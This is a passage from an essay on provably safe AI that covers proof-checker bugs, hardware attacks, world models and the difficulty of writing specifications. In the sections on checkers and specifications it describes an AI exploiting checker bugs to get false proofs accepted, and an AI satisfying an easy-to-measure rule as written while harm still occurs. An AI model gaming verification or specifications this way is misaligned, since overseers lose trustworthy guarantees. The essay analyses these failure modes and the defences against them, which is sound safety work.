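Tegmark and Omohundro point out that Metamath has a proof checker of only 300 lines of Python. People can examine a program that short thoroughly, and then they don't have to understand the proofs it accepts. But many checkers in use are larger, and all the proposals fail if the checker accepts a false proof. This is a practical concern. Breitner describes bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker Sun had proposed for Linux.

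More powerful proof search makes such bugs more dangerous. An AI that searches for any text the checker will accept may find one that exploits a bug, especially if the statement it has to prove is false. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the search rewards accepted text whether or not the proof is sound. But proofs that are easier to produce also make it easier to verify the checker itself, as Cai and colleagues did for Keel. Running several independently written checkers also helps, since a false proof would have to get past all of them.

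The checker also depends on the machine it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, or even destroy dangerous materials. They recognise that this gives attackers a new way to disable a device, by triggering its defences.

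Finally, a valid proof may be about the wrong thing. Ammann points out that a regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe it concerns the system the company actually uses. In Necula's exchange, the kernel solves this by working out the conditions to be proved from the program it is about to run. That is much harder for a factory or a power grid.

### Does the proof describe the real world?

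*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. He says a proof based on current physics might lose relevance when physicists revise their theories, and he suspects that any design with such a proof would need far too much computation to build. AIXItl seems to fit this concern about computation, since it has proofs about its programs but cannot run on any real computer.

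Revisions to physics are probably not the most pressing concern. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are accurate enough within the range where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within that range. But even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on details of human cells that people have to learn by observation.

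People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the verifier should check each possibility. A car would have to be safe whether a pedestrian waits or steps into the road. This makes the guarantee stronger, but if the list is too broad, no useful behaviour will pass. For example, a car that must allow for a pedestrian jumping out at any moment can hardly drive along a busy street.

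Dalrymple and colleagues reject the objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model. They argue that a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This doesn't establish that people could read or check those models, and an AI might also cause great harm without predicting the consequences well. They also reply, more convincingly, that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least means writing them down, where others can challenge them.

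Proof search that needs less compute does little to answer this objection. It lets people use more detailed models and allow for more possibilities, but the value of ε in the formula still depends on observation rather than proofs.

### What belongs in the specification?

Some specifications are short. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to state that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Even this specification would let in a thief with a stolen password, because the password is a valid credential.

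"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to state. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their situation. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn against substituting something easier to measure. A substitute may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop tracking it when a capable AI looks for actions that satisfy the rule as written.

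It can help to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but the requirement that a self-driving car must not hit pedestrians can be written in terms of positions and speeds. The proof then has to allow for the camera failing to recognise someone.

It is also difficult to prove that a program won't harm other systems. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database, and an undiscovered bug makes the database erase its records. The program could cause this harm while meeting every rule its designers thought of. A proof about the program could rule this out only if the specification described every system the program might reach, including all their unknown faults.

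The best answer is to prove something about the database instead, because its owner knows its code and can specify that no series of requests from outsiders may erase records. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies heavily on this approach, since they want to secure both the AI and the infrastructure it could attack. Proof search that took less computation would help a great deal, because there is so much old software to replace. Old systems remain vulnerable until they are replaced, and some targets, such as the human body, cannot be redesigned to make a proof possible.

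Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help write specifications by proposing them, criticising them, and looking for cases where two versions give different verdicts, so that people can decide which verdict they want. Ammann expects writing specifications to become more important as machines take over the proofs, because people's trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. An untrusted AI can safely write a proof because a checker will catch its mistakes, but no proof checker can determine whether a specification written by the AI leaves out something people care about.
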